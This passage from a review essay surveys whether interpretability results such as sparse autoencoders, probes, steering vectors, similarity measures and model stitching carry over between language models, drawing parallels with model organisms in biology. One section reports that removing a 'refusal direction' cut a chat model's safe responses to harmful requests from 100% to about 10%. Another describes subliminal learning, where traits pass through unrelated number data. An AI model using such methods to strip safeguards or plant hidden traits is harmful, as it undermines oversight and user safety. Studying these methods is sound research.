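The penalty in the SAE formula given earlier produced by far the most stable features but the least accurate reconstruction. Longer training reduced TopK's share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

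### Do larger dictionaries agree less?

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matching features falls as dictionaries grow, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They propose that models build each representation from a few "atomic" features out of a very large set. If so, a small SAE should find the most common of these features, and a larger one should find those and add rarer ones.

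SAE dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features were trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries, at the same 0.7 threshold. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

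The two findings are compatible if common features recur across seeds and rare ones depend on the seed. The percentage of features that match could then fall while the number of matches rises. In Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000 features, more than the Pythia dictionary had in total. But Peng and colleagues did not isolate the effect of seed, because the dictionaries they compared differed in size and training data. To settle the question, researchers could train several very large dictionaries that differ only in seed and check whether the shared features are mostly the common ones.

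### Two ways to compare whole layers

Researchers can avoid matching individual parts by asking whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. One popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, researchers subtract the average activations from those for every input. They then make a table with one entry for each pair of inputs, which is the dot product of the two lists of activations. If *A* and *B* are the tables for the two models,

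CKA = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*. The result is 1 if the tables are identical apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

The other measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, researchers find the *k* most similar inputs in each model and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbours on both lists / *k*)

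Suppose two models each place six words on a line:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With *k* = 1, every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1. But model A puts vehicles between animals and colours, while model B puts colours in the middle. The CKA is only 0.25. (With a single dimension, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions.)

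Two models can also have a high CKA with no nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose model A places four animals at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and four vehicles at 100, 101, 103 and 104, and model B swaps the middle two in each group. Every nearest neighbour changes, so the overlap is 0, but the CKA is above 0.99 because animals are far from vehicles in both models. CKA depends mostly on the large-scale layout and overlap on small-scale detail, so neither measure can replace the other.

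### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis covers networks with different architectures, training data and training objectives, including networks that handle different kinds of input. To test it, researchers give vision models photographs and language models captions of the same photographs, then check whether better language models have representations more similar to those of the vision models.

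Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models might only appear to converge:

- **Width:** When a layer has many more activations than there are inputs, each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other inputs. The tables for any two such layers look alike for this reason alone, which raises their CKA. Some of the layers in the test had eight times as many activations as there were inputs.
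- **Depth:** Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models provide more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took a score, *τ*, that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and treated it as zero:

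calibrated score = (observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if this is negative

For example, a large model with a score of 0.5 and a *τ* of 0.4 gets a calibrated score of 0.17, while a small model with a score of 0.3 and a *τ* of 0.1 gets 0.22. The large model looks more similar to the vision model than the small one does before calibration, but less similar afterwards.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 photographs with captions. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on overlap in this test, because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours.

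They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours or the overall layout. They called this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

### Replies to the calibration result

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, since overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, they added a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that both trees shared. Agreement between the trees survived calibration and generally grew with model size. The growth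 weakened when the links' lengths also had to match, as it did for nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues) challenged both accounts. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that the models shared were of this kind. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 and adds little evidence of global agreement.

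Shi and colleagues object to the calibration when it is applied to a search for the best pair of layers. The highest score that chance can produce depends on properties of each model taken separately and can rise with model size, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For the first generation of Llama models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Taken literally, this would mean that larger Llama models resemble vision models less. They could predict the drop without comparing the language and vision models. When they used a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend.

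Gröger and colleagues were right that raw CKA scores are misleading for models of different sizes. But the reply shows that the corrected result depends on how researchers choose the layers, so it is still unclear whether models converge on a common overall layout. Shi and colleagues also point out that the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis came from nearest-neighbour overlap, which is too weak a test to support a claim about the whole layout.

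Even the evidence from neighbours depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, found that the overlap falls sharply on larger test sets if *k*, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so models have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger test. When *k* grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

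### Untrained models can look more alike

These studies compared vision models with language models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with one another on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They included untrained models with random weights as a control.

| | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
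| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike by both measures, probably because similar architectures with random weights pass on similar information about the words in a text, while training leads each model to transform the text in its own way. Usama and Chang did not calibrate these scores, and with only 800 inputs, layer width will have raised the CKA figures. Width has much less effect on nearest-neighbour overlap, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

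The comparison also depends on the layer. In the same study, trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers, higher than the untrained models' 0.864. The control shows that a score of 0.8 or 0.9 is no evidence that models have learned the same things, but it doesn't show that training always makes them less alike.

Usama and Chang also split each trained model at the first layer where a probe could tell whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They suggest that findings about how models process input should carry over to other models, but findings about how they reason towards an answer probably won't. The evidence for this division is mixed, because the study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

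Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, because if models become alike because they represent reality correctly, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few ways to do arithmetic correctly, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it separately.

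### Matching up to a rotation

Two models might have the same features but represent them in different directions. Similarly, if one map of a city has north at the top and another is turned by 37°, all the distances are the same, but coordinates from one map lead to the wrong place on the other. Such a rotation affects a direct comparison of SAE directions, but not CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, which depend only on how a model's activations for different inputs relate to one another.

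In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposes that this is the main difference between transformers trained with different seeds. The evidence comes from nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters each and from a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than predicting the average activation every time would.

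McCann then gave both models the same text and looked for the rotation that best lined up their activations. If *X* and *Y* hold the activations of the two models, with one row per token, this means choosing the rotation *R* that minimises

‖*X* − *YR*‖²

After this single step, the fraction of variance the SAE explained was at most 0.025 lower in the second model than in its own. The rotations were also about as large as random ones. By the usual measure, a random rotation in 512 dimensions should differ from no rotation by about √(2 × 512) = 32, and the Pythia rotations were within 0.1% of that.

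A rotation is plausible because the task doesn't fix the directions of a transformer's running total, to which every layer adds its results. If all the directions were rotated, and the weights that read from the total and write to it were rotated to match, the model would give much the same answers. Neurons in the MLP blocks can't be rotated in this way, because each one applies its own threshold-like function to its input. That may be why Gurnee and colleagues could find any matching neurons.

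McCann found that about 98% of the SAE features in one model had a decoder direction in the other with a similarity above 0.5, before any alignment. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which should leave almost no such matches in 512 dimensions. The matches could come from the SAEs themselves if they started from the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched SAE features between layers of Gemma 2, because all of those SAEs started from the same seed. If this explains McCann's matches, the 98% figure is not evidence of shared features, though the improvement in reconstruction after rotation still is.

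If McCann is right, researchers must align two models before comparing the directions of their features. Comparing when features are active requires no alignment, since a rotation does not change which tokens activate a feature. Wang and colleagues matched features by when they were active, which helps explain why they found so much agreement between models with different seeds.

McCann's claim is stronger than the Aristotelian hypothesis, because a rotation preserves distances as well as neighbours. But the claim covers models that are much more alike. So far it rests on a single-author preprint, and McCann notes that nobody has tested it on models with more than 10 billion parameters. A rotation cannot relate layers of different widths, so aligning a small model with a large one requires a more flexible map.

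## Moving results between related and unrelated models

Some language models do have a common ancestor. Developers usually train a base model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to make a chat assistant or a model specialized for mathematics. The fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, which is the closest thing neural networks have to homology. This should make results easier to carry over, because it also starts with the base model's features in the same directions. Researchers can try a tool from one model directly on the other, without the rotation McCann needed for separately trained models.

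### Sparse autoencoders in fine-tuned models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on a middle layer of the base model Mistral-7B, then ran the chat version with that layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions. This raised the chat model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from 1.70 to 1.80. An SAE trained on the chat model itself raised it to 1.78. The base SAE's reconstructions explained 61% of the variance, compared with 69% for the chat SAE's.

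These figures exclude unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The base SAE reconstructed them very badly, but training it on another 5 million tokens solved the problem, whereas the chat SAE had needed 800 million tokens from scratch. Transfer failed altogether in Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount. As with species, transfer depends partly on how far two models have diverged since their common ancestor.

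*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, also found that SAEs trained on the base model hardly harmed a fine-tuned model's predictions. One explanation it offers is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features count, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, the loss can be low even when the SAE lacks the features that distinguish a chat model from its base model. In *Llama Scope* (2024), one SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model it was trained on, but by only 0.090 in the fine-tuned model. The SAE didn't necessarily suit the fine-tuned model better, because the text used in the second test may have been easier to predict from imperfectly reconstructed activations.

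In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs on web text at three depths in six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they tested the SAEs on conversations instead of web text, and by another 2–3% when they also switched to the chat model. More of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar text than from fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better, with a quarter as much training data.

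A base model and its chat version can activate the same features at different times. Galichin and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 2B. Using an SAE trained on the base model, they chose the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate a known "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. They then chose 64 features in the same way from the base model's activations. Only five features appeared in both sets, and removing the direction built from the second set left about 70% of responses safe.

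The dictionary carried over from the base model to the chat model, but knowing when its features were active in the base model did not reveal which ones the chat model used when refusing requests. The old gene programme behind a bat's wing presents a similar problem.

Fine-tuning may change the deepest layers most. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs in Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. SAEs trained on the base model worked well in the fine-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. To find what fine-tuning has changed, researchers can also use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

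### Probes and steering directions

Probes take less compute than SAEs because each detects a single property. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about a text's authorship. It scored them with d′, which measures how far apart a probe places two groups relative to the spread within them. While the models were reading the text, moving a probe between a base model and its final version lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the position where the answer forms, probes carried over only partly, and hardly at all in one test of Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models use the information more than how they represent it.

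A probe trained on a base model can still work on a fine-tuned version of that model, even when the relevant direction has rotated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this for probes that detect harmful requests in reasoning models, which developers made by fine-tuning a base model on another model's outputs.

Steering is a harder test because the direction has to change what the model does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added to a model's activations, then swapped them between related models. A vector from the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the base model 28% of the gain it got from its own vector. In one Qwen family, a vector from the mathematics model gave the base model 74% of the gain it got from its own.

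*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) also moved vectors from fine-tuned models to the base models they descend from. The vectors captured how the fine-tuned models respond to a written instruction. In three base models, they raised accuracy nearly as high as in the fine-tuned models. A base model may thus be able to use a vector that it rarely produces by itself.

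### Subliminal learning as a test of ancestry

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
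2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Two comparisons make this experiment a test of shared ancestry. A control student trains on numbers the same teacher generated without the instruction to prefer cats, to check whether training on numbers alone changes the student's preferences. Another student, made from a different base model, trains on the numbers the teacher generated with the instruction. In the original study, the trait passed on mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

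Traits can transfer much more strongly between related models than between unrelated ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and students trained on those answers. The best student from the teacher's base model gained 32.5 percentage points at letter counting, while a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

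Cloud and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with small image networks, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses that version. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has extra outputs that are not used in the task. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, yet becomes better at recognising digits it has never seen. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that when two networks start from the same weights, copying any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have moved.

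*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied the mechanism in language models and found that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. This vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student built from the same model can imitate those changes by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love cats. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the trait. A different model would need a different vector to produce the same changes in the numbers. Consistent with this, an OLMo model's own vectors made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

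### Transfer without a shared base model

If only related models could pass on traits in this way, subliminal learning could be used to test whether two models are related. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked whether transfer requires relatedness by varying what teacher and student share. They matched each student with a control trained in the same way on numbers from an ordinary base model, and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did. The right-hand column gives the median increase over the matched control among those students only.

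| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo:** same base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
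| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Pythia and OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce, so the effect does not require a shared base model, though sharing one makes it much larger. A strong effect is therefore good evidence of common ancestry, while a weak one could come from unrelated models. This contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the models must share their starting weights. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, but this was hardly a problem with OLMo.

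Failing to find the effect is poor evidence that two models are unrelated, because the effect is fragile even between closely related models. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when they kept that instruction and in 13% when they removed it, compared with 9% before training. They also found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, although Tang and colleagues did find one when training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

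Related models can also lose their advantage when the student learns from more than the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. The preference then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and teachers that shared the student's base model had no consistent advantage. These probabilities contain much more obvious information about the preference than lists of numbers do, since they include the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In a related experiment, removing those names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect.

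### Model stitching

Researchers who want to move features between separately trained models usually have to fit a map first. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for three pairs of models of different sizes. They ran both models on the same text and fitted one map from the small model to the large one, and another in the opposite direction:

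up(*h*) = *hP*↑ + *b*↑

down(*h*) = *hP*↓ + *b*↓

Here *h* is a list of activations, *P* is a table of weights and *b* is a constant shift. Training minimised the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty when applying the up map and then the down map, or the reverse, did not return the original activations.

To test the maps, the researchers ran a text through one model to the halfway point or later, converted the activations, and ran them through the remaining layers of the other model. The table shows the next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

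| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Only one of the six stitched combinations matches even the smaller of its two original models, and the rest do worse than either model alone, so Chen and colleagues are generous in describing the stitched models' predictions as close to the originals'. Stitching from the small Gemma model to the large one raises the loss by 0.92 compared with the large model, which means the correct next token typically gets about 40% of the probability the large model gives it. But the stitched models still predict text, so a simple map preserves much of what the second model needs.

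The maps can also carry an SAE from the small model to the large one. The researchers map the large model's activations down, apply the small model's SAE, and map the result back up. These steps combine into a new SAE, in which each dictionary direction *d* becomes *dP*↑. By itself, the new SAE isn't very good and leaves as much as 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma. One reason is that the transferred features span at most as many dimensions as the small model's activations have, which is fewer than the large model's have.

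A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training a new one. When Chen and colleagues trained an SAE for Pythia 160M this way, they needed 30–50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance. That figure counts the computation used to fit the maps, but not to collect the activations or train the small model's SAE, which they assumed already existed. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the saving may not carry over to frontier models.

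### What stitched features still do

A transferred feature should also have the same function in the new model. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for more specific meanings.

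Probes moved from Pythia 70M to 160M were nearly as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Steering with moved directions was less reliable. The researchers took directions that make a model answer in another European language and moved them between the two Gemma models. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and generally did better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. One feature in GPT-2 small makes a later attention head stop attending to earlier text. In GPT-2 medium it kept that role but also acquired the opposite one, and the researchers could not explain why.

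McCann reports that rotations carried SAEs well between Pythia models with different seeds, but that steering vectors moved between those models had the opposite of their intended effect. Good reconstruction of the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work.

Each pair of models that Chen and colleagues stitched together came from one family and shared a tokenizer and training data. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes a way to transfer behavioural directions between families. Researchers run every model on the same set of "anchor" texts and describe a direction by its relation to the anchors' activations instead of by its raw coordinates. They average this description over several source models, then use the anchors to rebuild the direction in a model from a new family. The new model needs no examples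 of the behaviour.

### How independent are separately trained models?

Models with separate pretraining can still have a lot in common:

- **Training text.** Many developers draw on the same web pages, and researchers often compare models trained on identical collections. Pythia and the Mamba model that Wang and colleagues compared with it are one example.
- **Design.** Most models are transformers, and those in one family also split text into the same tokens.
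- **Other models' outputs.** Tang and colleagues cite Gemma 2 as an example of training small models on a larger one's next-token probabilities, so the two Gemma models that Chen and colleagues stitched may have learned from the same teacher.
- **Starting weights.** Even these are sometimes the same by accident. Tang and colleagues discovered that a set of published Pythia models, meant to differ in their starting weights, did not, and had to train replacements.

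Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs complicates the contrast between descent and convergence. The student inherits no weights, but some of its resemblance to the teacher comes from that training. Biologists face a similar problem with bacteria, which can pick up genes from species that are not their ancestors.

When two models have the same feature, it may come from something they share, such as training on the same web pages, or it may be a solution that any good learner would reach. To tell these apart, researchers can change one possible cause at a time, as Tang and colleagues did. Their OLMo results suggest that shared text can matter at least as much as shared starting weights, though the differences are small. A fuller test would train models on texts that overlap to different degrees. If the models' features became less alike as the overlap shrank, the common text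 would explain at least part of the resemblance. Using only text written before chatbots became common would rule out other models' outputs as the cause.

If models share a feature because it helps with their task, models that need it should develop it even from different text and with different architectures, and models that don't need it should often lack it. The addition experiments by Fu and colleagues came close to testing this, since remainders became readable only when they were useful for the task. For ordinary language, it is harder to tell whether models share a feature because it helps or because they learned from similar text, since even collections with no pages in common describe the same world.

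The distinction between shared causes and shared solutions matters less to a researcher who only wants to reuse an SAE on the next model in a family, since that model will probably share most of the same causes. It matters more when developers change the training text or the architecture, because features that come from a shared cause may then disappear, while those that come from a shared solution should survive.

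## How much transfer affects the speed of understanding in each field

When a finding carries over, researchers don't have to rediscover it in each new species or network. How much time this saves depends on how often findings carry over, how much work it takes to check them, and what else the researchers could have done.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What carried over | Level | Distance | How researchers checked |
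|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast cell-division genes | Human genes can replace 47% of the essential yeast genes tested that have one human ortholog, and 41% when genes with several are included | A protein's basic job in the cell | 1 to 1.5 billion years | Put the human gene into yeast and see whether the cells grow |
| Human gene functions | 62% of annotations come from related genes | The function of a gene | About 80 million years (mouse) to 4 billion (*E. coli*) | Later experiments on the human genes, for about one annotation in nine |
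| Mouse models of disease | The direction of shared gene responses, but few treatments | The whole body | About 80 million years | Patients' blood samples and clinical trials |
| Curve and frequency detectors | The detectors and, for frequency detectors, some of the wiring | A single feature and its circuit | Architecture and, in a few tests, training images | Generated images and the networks' weights |
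| Modular addition | Numbers arranged on circles, with several frequencies combined | The general method, but not the exact frequencies | Seed and architecture | Remove frequencies, or replace neurons with formulas |
| Attention circuits | Induction reliably, larger circuits in part | A circuit | Seed, size, model family and architecture | Remove attention heads or swap activations |
| Neurons, features and geometry | 1–4% of neurons, many features, and much of which inputs are neighbours | From single neurons to whole layers | From a change of seed to a different kind of input | Mostly by comparing activity |
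| Related language models | Most SAEs and probes, some steering directions | Tools and directions | Further training of the same base model | Use the tool on the second model |

The rows can't be compared directly, because evolutionary time and differences in architecture have no common unit and the percentages count different things. But they suggest where transfer tends to fail. In biology, the basic functions of single proteins carry over between very distantly related species, while a drug's effect on a whole body often doesn't carry over to humans even from mice, whose lineage split from ours only about 80 million years ago, according to Feuermann and colleagues. In neural networks, simple features and general methods carry over better than the particular parts that implement them.

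### A simple model of the work saved

A simple model can illustrate how success rates like these might affect the speed of research, but it is not a result from the literature.

Suppose that studying one system from scratch costs 1 unit of work. Researchers who already have a finding from another system can check whether it holds in the new one, at a cost of *c*. It holds with probability *p*. If it fails, they study the new system from scratch and pay the full cost of 1. The average cost of each new system is then *c* + (1 − *p*). For *N* systems, the total is *N* without transfer and 1 + (*N* − 1)(*c* + 1 − *p*) with it. As *N* grows, the ratio between the two approaches

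speed-up = 1 / (*c* + 1 − *p*)

| Probability that a finding holds (*p*) | Speed-up if *c* = 0.1 | Speed-up if *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Checking old findings saves no time when *p* = *c*, and wastes time when *p* is lower than *c*. The speed-up also builds gradually, because the first system always takes 1 full unit of time. With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the speed-up is 3.6 after ten systems and approaches 5 only after many more.

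Findings that fail to transfer greatly reduce the overall speed-up. If half of a field's findings transfer 90% of the time and the other half transfer 30% of the time, the overall speed-up (with *c* = 0.1) is 2. This is well below 3.1, the average of the two halves' separate speed-ups (5 and 1.25), because researchers spend most of their time on the half that transfers less often.

The chief assumption is that researchers detect every failure and then redo the work in full. If *p* = 0.3, *c* = 0.1 and the check catches only half of the failures, researchers redo the work for 35% of systems instead of 70%, and the apparent speed-up rises from 1.25 to 2.2. But they also have a wrong account of 35% of systems. A field with poor checks can therefore seem to move faster than one with good checks, which is a reason to distrust claims of transfer that rest only on correlated activity.

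Even a failed transfer can reduce the work of starting over. Chen and colleagues used stitching to move SAEs between models. The transferred SAEs worked poorly at first, but using them as a starting point cut the computation for a new SAE by 30–50%. If redoing the work takes a fraction *r* of the original effort, the speed-up becomes 1 / (*c* + (1 − *p*)*r*). With *p* = 0.3, *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.6, the speed-up is 1.9, compared with 1.25 when *r* = 1.

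The formula is hard to fill in with real numbers. PAN-GO's estimated reliability of 90–97% looks like a value for *p*, though it probably understates the errors. But confirming an inferred function in a human gene by experiment may take about as much work as discovering it there, so *c* could be close to 1. Biologists save work here mainly by accepting most of the inferences without a new experiment. For network circuits, a check often takes little work, since researchers can remove a few attention heads and see what happens, but *p* varies a great deal from one circuit to another.

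### Experiments on people and on closed models

The model assumes that researchers could study any system from scratch with enough work. Biologists often can't do this with humans. Nobody could repeat Nurse's search for yeast mutants on people. Biologists might have learned some of the same things from human cells in a dish or from patients with rare mutations, but they would have had to wait for suitable methods or patients. Besides saving time, transfer therefore gives biologists access to knowledge, a benefit the formula leaves out.

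Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than living organisms. Gurnee and colleagues point out that researchers can observe every part of a network, run it on any input and change its internals however they like, cheaply and at the speed of a computer. Researchers who have a network's weights can experiment on it directly, so they never need another network as a substitute for experiments that would be unethical or impossible on the first.

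Most outside researchers, however, don't have the weights of the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. Like biologists studying other species, outside researchers can experiment on an open model and hope that the results also apply to a closed one. But biologists can often check a result in human tissue or a clinical trial, while outsiders can't look inside a closed model to check for the same circuit. They also can't tell from a four-month gap in capability how similar the two models are inside.

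### Species last longer than leading models

For most purposes, the budding yeast that Hartwell studied in 1970 is the same organism that researchers used in 2015 to test human genes. Results about a species can therefore accumulate for decades. Biologists have encouraged this by concentrating on certain species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms*, the US National Institutes of Health named an official set in 2000 that included the mouse, rat, fruit fly and zebrafish. Ankeny and Leonelli (2010) argue that standardisation distinguishes model organisms from other experimental species and lets researchers combine results and compare them across species.

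The set of species that biologists study changes somewhat over time. *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* finds that researchers have used a growing variety of organisms since 1975 and disputes that a handful of species dominates the field. But starting work on a new species doesn't make the old ones outdated.

Leading AI models change much faster. In July 2026 Epoch AI tracked which language model had led its capabilities index since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index.

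If it took a year to understand one of these models from scratch, about seven new leaders would appear in that time, at one every seven weeks. The work would take about ten weeks if earlier findings made it five times faster, which is still longer than the median lead. If findings rarely carried over and made it only 1.25 times faster, it would take about 42 weeks.

This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is. Epoch AI counted any increase in score as a change of lead, even when the difference was within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. People also keep using a model after it loses the lead. And a new leader is not always a completely new system. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead to OpenAI's o1. Many SAEs and probes should still work on a new model that comes from the same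 base model as the old one, though there is less reason to expect this when developers have trained a new base model.

Like biologists, interpretability researchers have partly solved the problem by returning to the same few models. They were still publishing studies of GPT-2 small in 2026, when it was far behind the leading models. Using the same model makes results easy to compare, as using a standard strain of yeast does in biology. But biologists had good evidence that yeast and human cells share much of their machinery, while most of the evidence that small language models resemble the largest ones comes from comparisons among small and medium-sized models.

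### Better instruments

A field can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with transfer. Olah and colleagues begin *Zoom In* by noting that new instruments have repeatedly created new sciences. Microscopes revealed cells, and x-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA. Olah and colleagues hope that tools for visualising neurons will do something similar for neural networks. But an instrument isn't always enough. According to the essay, scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell.

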